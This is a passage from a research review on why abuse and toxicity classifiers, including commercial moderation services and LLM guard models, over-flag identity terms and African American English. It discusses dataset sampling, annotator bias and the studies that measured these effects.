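Wiegand and colleagues attribute poor transfer between datasets to how the datasets were sampled. In their comparison, classifiers trained on datasets that start from a random sample and add likely abuse ("boosted random sampling") work fairly well on other datasets built the same way, while classifiers trained on datasets that start from chosen topics ("biased topic sampling") do badly on other datasets.

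About three quarters of the abusive posts in the Wikipedia and Founta datasets contain a word from a list of abusive terms, against 44% in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. A classifier that has learned to spot swearing will therefore do well on both the Wikipedia and Founta data, even though one consists of Wikipedia comments and the other of tweets. The datasets also define abuse differently. The Waseem and Hovy labels cover racism and sexism, while the Wikipedia labels cover rudeness of any kind.

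### Sampling method or source of the text?

One way to separate these explanations is to apply both sampling methods to the same text. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, did this with two large collections from Jigsaw's contests, the extended Wikipedia data and 1.8 million posts from the comment platform Civil Comments. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each collection, some at random and some by searching for topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". Because the Wikipedia collection included extra comments by blocked users, a random draw from it counted as boosted random sampling. They assumed the same of Civil Comments, although they did not know how its makers had collected the posts.

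They concluded that the source of the text can affect results more than the sampling method, and put the difference between the two methods in their samples at about 1%. Their F1 scores for the abusive class support the conclusion but not the 1%:

| Collection | Boosted random sampling | Topic sampling | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.59 | 51.95 | 13.64 |
| Civil Comments | 33.70 | 28.85 | 4.85 |
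| Difference between collections | 31.89 | 23.10 | |

Moving from one collection to the other changes F1 by 23 to 32 points, while changing the sampling method changes it by 5 to 14. The source matters more here, but 14 points is a large effect. The 1% is close to the difference in accuracy on Civil Comments (92.8% against 91.7%), but accuracy is a poor measure for rare classes.

Part of the 14-point difference may come from the prevalence of abuse. The topic samples from Wikipedia were 6.2% abusive, compared with 9.5% for the random ones, so the classifier trained on them had fewer harmful examples to learn from. Prevalence can't explain why topic samples also led to a lower F1 on Civil Comments, where they contained more abuse than the random ones.

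The two collections also came from different platforms, and Razo and Kübler had to use different rules for each to turn the annotators' ratings into labels. Some of the 23 to 32 points may therefore reflect the labels rather than the writing.

A bigger limitation is that Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample. The Waseem and Hovy data looked good when tested this way, and its faults appeared only when classifiers were tested on other data. Topic sampling could therefore do more damage than the table shows. The topic samples may also have done less damage than a typical keyword search would, because they came from large collections that already contained plenty of ordinary discussion of those topics. A low F1 on such a sample may mean only that it is hard to tell abuse from heated argument about immigration.

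Razo and Kübler also sampled Civil Comments with a single topic word, "Trump". The abusive-class F1 was 38.9, higher than with either the wider list of topics or the random sample. The share of abusive posts had also risen, to 13.6%, which probably helped. A team choosing between the three seed sets by F1 alone would have picked the narrowest.

### The harmless examples need to be varied too

The harmless class can be just as lopsided. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to sort about 160,000 of the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Eleven of the topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as citing sources, deleting images and formatting pages. They accounted for 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier could learn from this that comments about citations are usually harmless, which is true on Wikipedia but of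 little use elsewhere.

To test this, they trained a classifier on the Wikipedia comments and ran it on tweets from the Founta and the Waseem and Hovy data. They then retrained it without the comments on Wikipedia-specific topics. The table gives the percentage of tweets in each group that the classifier labelled correctly, which for the four harmful groups is its recall.

| Tweets | All Wikipedia comments | Harmless Wikipedia-specific comments removed | All Wikipedia-specific comments removed |
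|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the harmless comments improved every figure slightly and, unlike lowering the threshold, reduced both false positives and false negatives. F1 on Wikipedia itself stayed at 0.97 even after the team discarded more than half of the data.

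They also trained a classifier on only the Wikipedia-specific comments. It caught more of the abusive tweets but wrongly flagged many more of the normal ones. All its harmless examples were about running an encyclopedia, so it tended to treat anything else as toxic.

The amount of data mattered less than its content. When the training set had equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, expanding it from 10,000 to 30,000 comments did not change average accuracy.

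The gains from removing comments were small compared with what the classifier still missed, which was at least 70% of the sexist tweets in every version. Removing comments can weaken a false association, but it can't add examples of sexism that the Wikipedia data lacks. Different definitions probably also explain some of the misses, since Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as offensive if it criticised a minority without a well-founded argument, and such a tweet can be polite.

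Swearing had the opposite effect. One topic consisted almost entirely of obscenities, and 97% of the comments in it were toxic. The classifier caught nearly all the abusive tweets that fell under this topic but labelled only 26% of the normal ones correctly. About one in a thousand normal tweets fell under it, so these errors barely affected the overall accuracy of 96%.

All these tests used tweets that researchers had at least partly selected for abuse. *HateDay* (2024) instead sampled 240,000 tweets at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Publicly available hate speech classifiers did far worse on this sample than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. They had trouble telling hateful tweets from ones that were offensive but not hateful. The academic datasets also differed from Twitter in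 which groups were targeted most often.

Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect seed set, because precision falls when harmful posts are rarer. The mismatch in targets is harder to explain that way, but one would expect it when researchers choose the search terms.

### The people who labelled the data

Annotators' views also shape what a classifier learns. Davidson and colleagues found that their annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as merely offensive. A sexist insult could therefore count as hate speech in the Waseem and Hovy data but not in the Davidson data. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and then had one outside annotator review the labels. Most disagreements were about sexism, and nearly all the reviewer's changes relabelled a tweet from hateful to harmless.

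Founta and colleagues hired workers online, two thirds of them men. Of these workers, 48% came from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States, although all the tweets were in English. Many of the annotators therefore probably lived far from the people whose tweets they judged, though this doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested whether the annotators' gender affects what a classifier learns. They used Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten people. For each comment that both men and women had rated, they drew ten ratings from the men, ten from the women and ten from a mixture, allowing repeats. They trained ten classifiers on each kind of rating and tested every classifier on all three kinds.

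Classifiers trained on women's labels caught about as many toxic comments as those trained on men's labels. Of the comments that women rated as toxic, they caught 42.7% and 42.0% respectively. Of the comments that men rated as toxic, they caught 46.7% and 46.4%. Both were about four percentage points worse at finding what women considered toxic. Classifiers trained on a mixture of men's and women's labels caught more than either, on both sets of ratings.

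Binns and colleagues describe the gap as more false positives when measured against women's judgments. But in their table, the false positive rates differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the larger gap is in toxic comments that the classifiers missed.

The way the team drew the ratings may explain part of it. Only 29% of the annotators were women, so many comments had just a few ratings from women. An average that repeats the ratings of two or three people is less reliable than one based on six people, and a less reliable label is harder to predict. The team chose gender mainly because it made balanced samples easy to draw, and did not claim that the results would hold for men and women in general. The team also trained all 30 classifiers on the same selection of comments, so the experiment provides no evidence about abuse that the selection left out.

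Outright labelling mistakes may be common too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined a more recent dataset, HateXplain, in which several people had labelled each post. A new classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 problematic, or about 17% of the test set. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled as hate speech had no clear target. The reviewers did not check posts where the classifier and the label agreed, so they would have missed any labelling mistake that the classifier had learned from the training data and repeated on the test set.

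## How identity terms become false signals of harm

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". A safety classifier can learn to treat these words as signs of harm, as the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did with "football". The consequences are worse with identity terms, because the people who use them harmlessly are often members of the group describing themselves.

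### From a target's name to a learned signal

People who abuse a group usually name it, so a seed set with many examples of that abuse also contains the group's name many times. Harmless mentions of the group are common in everyday writing but scarce in the seed set, because nobody looked for them. During training, a classifier that raises the score of every text containing the name gets more of the abusive examples right and few of the harmless ones wrong, so it learns to treat the name as a sign of harm.

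Pointwise mutual information, which picked out the football words in the previous section, also measures this link. The fraction in its formula, called the lift, is the share of posts containing the word that are abusive, divided by the share of all posts that are abusive. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits, and each extra bit means the lift has doubled.

Wiegand and colleagues counted 256 mentions of "Jew" in a dataset that Warner and Hirschberg published in 2012. Almost 80% of them were in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts were abusive. The lift is 0.80/0.143, about 5.6, or 2.5 bits. The maximum, for a word that appeared only in abusive posts, would be 2.8 bits. A rare word can reach the maximum by chance if it appears just once, in an abusive post, but 256 mentions are too many for chance to explain the result.

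A very simple classifier starts from the overall odds of abuse and multiplies them by a factor for each word. The starting odds here are 14.3 to 85.7, or about 1 to 6. For posts containing "Jew" the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so the factor for that word is about 24. Other words in a long post can bring the odds back down, but a short post such as "my neighbour is a Jew" contains little other evidence, so the classifier gives it a score of about 0.8.

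Modern classifiers weigh words in combination and could learn that this sentence is harmless. But they need harmless examples to learn from, and this dataset has only about 50 harmless mentions of the word.

### "I am a gay man"

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in a Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The team compared how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below shows the lift.

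| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |

About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, and only about 270 were harmless.

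An ordinary test set barely registers this fault, because "gay" appears in only one comment in 200. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates, such as "I am a ___" and "I hate all ___", and filled the blanks with identity terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. The team added up the differences in false positive rate:

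$$\sum_{t}\left|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate over all template sentences, and FPR$_t$ is the rate over those containing term $t$. A classifier with the same false positive rate for every term would score zero.

To repair the classifier, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They chose the number for each term so that its share of toxic examples matched that of the dataset as a whole. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that encyclopedia articles were harmless, and when they checked 1,000 examples, 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another version with the same number of random passages.

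The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
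| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The repair cut the gap in false positive rates by 29% and hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. Adding random passages did not help, so the gain came from the content of the added text. The gap is totaled across the 51 terms on the team's list, but the totals are larger than one model could produce, so they probably add up the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

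### The same models on two kinds of sample

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained the same types of model on two collections of tweets. One was an extended version of Waseem and Hovy's data, limited to sexism and collected largely by keyword search. The other was the Founta data, drawn mostly at random. They tested the models on 576 pairs of template sentences, with the sentences in each pair differing only in gender.

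Models trained on the keyword data had false-positive gaps between 0.14 and 0.37, wrongly flagging sentences about women more often than sentences about men. For example, "You are a good woman" was classified as sexist. No model trained on the Founta data had a gap above 0.045. The sampling method may not account for all of this difference, because the Founta set is also more than three times as large and covers every kind of abuse. In a set labelled only for sexism, the harmful examples will often mention women, however a team collects them.

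Park and colleagues also tried adding copies of the training tweets with male and female words swapped, so that neither gender appeared more often with the harmful label. For one model, this cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.04 and lowered AUC on the original test data from 0.887 to 0.879. Part of that small loss may not matter in use, because the test data had the same skew as the training data, so a model could score higher by relying on the word "woman".

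### Separating false alarms from other errors

A classifier can do badly on texts about a group in several ways, and a single number does not distinguish them. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed three versions of AUC, each calculated on a different combination of harmless and harmful texts.

| Measure | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | What a low value indicates |
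|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier confuses harmful and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Do not mention it | False alarms on harmless mentions |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Do not mention the group | Mention it | Missed harm in texts about the group |

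The team applied them to two versions of Perspective API, the first and the sixth. Jigsaw had built the sixth using Dixon and colleagues' repair. These are the results on the template sentences:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, before and after | BPSN AUC, before and after | BNSP AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.43, 0.91 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| gay | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.57, 0.84 | 1.0, 1.0 |
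| lesbian | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.67, 0.98 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word. Among sentences containing the word, the first version could still tell toxic from harmless almost perfectly (subgroup AUC of 0.98). The word had raised the scores of both kinds, so no single threshold could work well. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless sentences about gay people would miss much of the abuse aimed at everyone else.

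The repair did less for real comments. Borkan and colleagues had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection, so phrases such as "same-sex marriage" counted too. The sixth version did better than the first on most measures for comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text, but the two versions differed much less when comments of all lengths were included. Results did not improve for groups such as black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Like a keyword search, this kind of repair depends on somebody listing the right terms.

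Word counts may not be enough to draw up that list. In Dixon and colleagues' data, "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, but the first version of Perspective gave harmless sentences containing the word a higher toxicity score than other harmless sentences about 85% of the time. The model may have applied what it had learned about "gay" to words with related meanings.

### Commercial moderation services

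Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. On one set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Such error rates depend on the test labels and on how hard each group's examples are. To avoid this, the team also took sentences containing an identity term and replaced only that term with the name of the dominant group. Most minority terms raised the score. The largest reported effect was for "gay", which added 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected overall.

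Terms for Latino and Asian people had little effect on the score or lowered it. The services, particularly Microsoft's, also tended to miss hate speech against these groups. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few toxic examples about them. If that is right, the seed set explains both errors, because a classifier raises false alarms about groups that appear often in its abusive examples and misses hate speech against groups that rarely appear there. The companies have not published enough about their training data for anyone to check this.

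The team also read a sample of the services' false alarms, using a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. They judged that 27% of Microsoft's false alarms were neutral sentences containing an identity term, as were 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Other false alarms involved factual descriptions of a group, replies that challenged hate speech, and reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves.

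### Language models as guards

Many operators now use guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is safe. Each starts from a general language model that has processed vast numbers of harmless mentions of every large group. That exposure might keep the guard model from treating identity terms as signs of harm.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared three guard models with two older kinds of system. They used HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, and took two groups of cases from it. One consists of harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, including neutral mentions of groups, quotations of hate speech by people objecting to it, and reclaimed slurs. The other consists of hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing. These are the English results:

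| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard beat both older systems on both measures, but it still flagged about a quarter of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard missed almost no harmful sentences but flagged more harmless ones than the keyword list did. The results for harmless sentences cover several kinds of sentence, so they do not isolate the effect of identity terms. The test also used the guards outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

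*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on ordinary web sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30% of sentences that mentioned women and 19% of those that mentioned men. The other two guards showed the same pattern. But every sentence in this comparison had set off at least one of four older filters, one of which is a list of sexual terms, so sexual content could explain part of the difference. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, which the team weighted towards cases where filters and guards disagreed, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guards flagged.

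Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the same word can be an attack or a sign of affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guards and general models on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned labelled each post. The systems' agreement with those labels was low, and in some cases worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though it too is a guard built for chatbot requests.

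ShieldGemma is a safety classifier that takes a written policy as input. When Chance and Chang added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its scores for derogatory posts fell. They concluded that the model had become more lenient without getting better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

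General models also flag harmless statements about identity. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the sentence, while Gemma 2 9B did not.

### When a group's name is real evidence

One could object that these classifiers have learned a real pattern. In the Civil Comments data, people judged 28.4% of comments mentioning gay people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Hartmann and colleagues selected sentences containing neutral identity words from the HateXplain dataset, and 85% of them were labelled hate speech. A classifier also needs to recognise group names to distinguish "I hate all Muslims", which is hate speech, from "I hate all Mondays", which is not.

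But how strongly an identity term predicts toxicity depends on where the text comes from. The odds that a comment was toxic were about 13 times as high when it contained the word "gay" in the Wikipedia training data, but less than 5 times as high when it mentioned gay people in Civil Comments. The comparison is rough, because the Wikipedia figure is based on the word itself and the Civil Comments figure on mentions that people identified. Still, it suggests that a classifier trained on the Wikipedia data would be far too likely to label comments that mention gay people in Civil Comments as toxic.

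Even in Civil Comments, nearly 72% of the comments mentioning gay people were harmless, so flagging a comment for the mention alone would usually be wrong. The mention may justify a slightly higher score when the rest of a comment is ambiguous, but "I am a gay man" is not ambiguous. On a support forum for gay teenagers, most posts might mention being gay, so the word "gay" would be almost useless for identifying harm, yet the classifier would still raise the score of every post that contained it.

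## How dialect comes to be scored as harm

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, as do some people who are not Black. Safety classifiers often give harmless AAE posts high scores even when the posts name no social group, so identity terms can't be the whole explanation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports, for example, that Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, at 95%.

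Sampling and labelling can each produce this bias, and the two causes are easy to confuse. In sampling, keyword lists for finding abuse contain words with ordinary uses in AAE, so searching with them returns many AAE posts, but only those that contain the listed words. In labelling, annotators who don't know the dialect may read a harmless AAE post as rude and mark it as offensive.

The causes need different remedies. Better annotators can correct wrong labels. But as with the football tweets, relabelling can't supply harmless posts that the search left out.

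### The gap between dialects

Tweets aren't labeled with their author's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from the words. They used a 2016 model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, who trained it on about 60 million tweets with location data, matching each tweet to census figures on race and ethnicity for the area it came from. The model estimates how closely a tweet's words resemble those typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Researchers treat a high score in the Black category as a sign of AAE and call text with a high score in the white category "white-aligned".

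Sap and colleagues applied the model to the Davidson data, where every tweet contains a term from the Hatebase list, and to the Founta data, which started from a random sample. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta data (about 0.35). Its correlation with hate speech labels was much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively.

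They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that the annotators had labelled differently.

| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | Harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
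| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | Harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers wrongly called AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than five times as often as white-aligned ones. They more often mistook harmful tweets for harmless ones when the tweets were white-aligned. Overall accuracy did not show this disparity. The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive.

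The true gap may be wider than the table shows, because the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels.

### What annotators know and believe

To test directly whether labelling was a cause, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of online workers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five ratings per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" when asked whether an AAE tweet was offensive.

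| What workers were told | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect information on whether workers found the tweets offensive themselves. Because every group rated the same tweets, the choice of tweets cannot explain the differences. But the experiment doesn't establish which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

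In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs were related to their ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated posts in African American English (AAE) as slightly more racist. The correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

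A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found somewhat clearer effects. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, though many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Annotators' race again made no difference to how they rated AAE. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore correct the labels less than one would expect, although neither study tested whether the annotators knew AAE.

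Beliefs mattered much more for posts that attacked Black people. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). A dataset labelled by such people could teach a classifier to miss anti-Black abuse and, to a smaller extent, to flag AAE.

### What keyword searches collect

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared five Twitter datasets, training a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in each. Three were the Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, and Founta datasets. The fourth was a smaller set that Waseem published alone in 2016, labeled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and the fifth was a harassment dataset that Golbeck and colleagues collected using ten keywords.

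They ran the classifiers on tweets by two groups of users: those whose tweets Blodgett's model rated, on average, at least 80% black-aligned, and those whose tweets it rated, on average, at least 80% white-aligned. For each label, they divided the share of black-aligned tweets that received it by the share of white-aligned tweets that did. A ratio of 2 means black-aligned tweets received the label at twice the rate.

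They then repeated the comparison separately for tweets containing each of two words, to check whether differences in vocabulary explained the gap. The words were the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which AAE speakers often use harmlessly, and "bitch".

| Training data | Label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
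| Waseem | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Comparing only tweets that contained the same word shrank most of the gaps and reversed a few, though the Founta classifier's gap for hate speech grew among tweets containing "bitch". A classifier can still harm AAE speakers when the ratio is near 1. The Founta classifier labelled more than 90% of tweets with the n-word hateful in both groups, but the word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and only 0.15% of white-aligned ones. By these figures, tweets with the word account for nearly two fifths of the overall gap in hate speech labels.

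The two words account for at most a fifth of the gap in "offensive" labels in the Davidson classifier. Other listed words probably explain some of the rest. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expect that the classifiers have also learned to link harmless features of AAE with abuse.

They trace part of the problem to how the Davidson data was collected, in earlier work led by Davidson himself. Some terms on the Hatebase list that are common in AAE appear on Twitter far more often than the list's other terms, so AAE tweets took up a disproportionate share of the dataset before anyone labelled them.

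The classifier trained on the activists' labels still called black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber take this as a sign that activists may share other annotators' biases. But the tweets the activists labeled came from the same keyword searches as the Waseem and Hovy data, so sampling could also explain the result.

A blocklist shows the effect of the words alone, because no annotator reads the pages it removes. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the one used for the C4 web corpus, which removed every page containing any listed word. They used Blodgett's model to assign each page a dialect:

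| Estimated dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Many of the removed pages were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% fell into groups of mostly sexual pages, while other groups covered medicine, law and politics. If a team looked for seed examples among the removed pages, a page classed as AAE would be about seven times as likely as a white-aligned page to be a candidate.

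### The trouble with inferring dialect

All these comparisons rely on Blodgett's model to identify AAE. If the model treats a swear word or slur as a sign of AAE, it is more likely to classify a rude tweet as AAE, whoever wrote it. The correlation between AAE and offensive labels would then partly reflect how the model identifies AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledge that this may have contributed to their results.

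The model is much less reliable on web pages than its scores suggest. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native AAE speakers read pages from C4 that the model had classed as AAE. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists, such as Lil Wayne.

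Dodge and colleagues' 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that Blodgett's model linked to Black Americans, many of which were probably not in AAE. Deas and colleagues used the same model, and their counts imply a similar rate of 37%. They also ran a separate tool that looks for grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". Among the pages the model had picked out, every AAE feature the tool checked became less common after blocklist filtering. This is better evidence that the blocklist removes real AAE, but it doesn't give a reliable removal rate.

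The model should work better on tweets, since it was trained on them. Its developers also found that tweets with high AAE scores contained known features of the dialect's grammar and pronunciation. In 2019, Sap and colleagues ran a check without the model, using tweets from people who had reported their own race. Their two classifiers gave tweets by African American authors an "offensive" or "abusive" score about 1.5 times as high, on average, as tweets by white authors. The ratio was just over 2 when they compared tweets by estimated dialect. The model's circularity may explain some of the difference between the two ratios, but Black authors also write many tweets in standard English, which would lower the ratio in the comparison by race.

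This check assumes that neither group writes more offensive tweets on average. The annotator experiment doesn't need this assumption, because it compares ratings of the same tweets.

### Dialect in image prompts

Another way to avoid estimating dialect is to write the same text in several dialects. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Not Safe for All* with 4,616 prompts for image generators, 2,216 asking for harmful images and 2,400 for harmless ones. They had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five dialects, then tested three safety filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

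The first row below gives the share of standard English prompts that each filter flagged. The other rows show how many percentage points that share rose or fell when the prompts were in dialect.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.8 | +16.5 | +4.3 | +15.1 | −3.1 |
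| Chicano | +28.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +2.4 | +4.8 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

OpenAI's service missed 70% of harmful prompts in standard English and more in dialect, though the increase was small by comparison. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, whereas NSFW-T flagged about twice as many in AAE as in standard English. NSFW-T scored a harmless prompt about a boy jumping on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in AAE.

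LatentGuard flagged more of the AAE prompts, both harmful and harmless. Only the higher rate on harmless prompts is an error, since harmful prompts should be flagged, but Kim and colleagues describe both as over-flagging.

To test whether the filters react to any unusual text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until, by an automatic similarity measure, they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, so its false alarms came from something specific to the dialects. For OpenAI's service, typos alone produced more than a third of the drop seen with AAE and about 60% of the drop with Jamaican English.

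The researchers also trained their own classifier, varying only the share of training data in dialect. With no dialect data, the false positive rates on dialect and standard English prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. The gap was 5.2 points with 0.5% of the data in dialect, and 0.1 points with 1%, or roughly 40 prompts. Each dialect prompt kept the label of its original, so biased labelling cannot explain the gap, and a lack of dialect examples was enough to cause it.

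Real AAE posts would probably need more than 40 examples. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. False alarms rose most for Chicano English, where the harmless rewrites were also the least similar to their originals. Their similarity score was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. Translating all the prompts back into standard English showed little change in meaning or toxicity, but some of the 28-point rise may still reflect changes in what the prompts described.

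### How one classifier can make both errors

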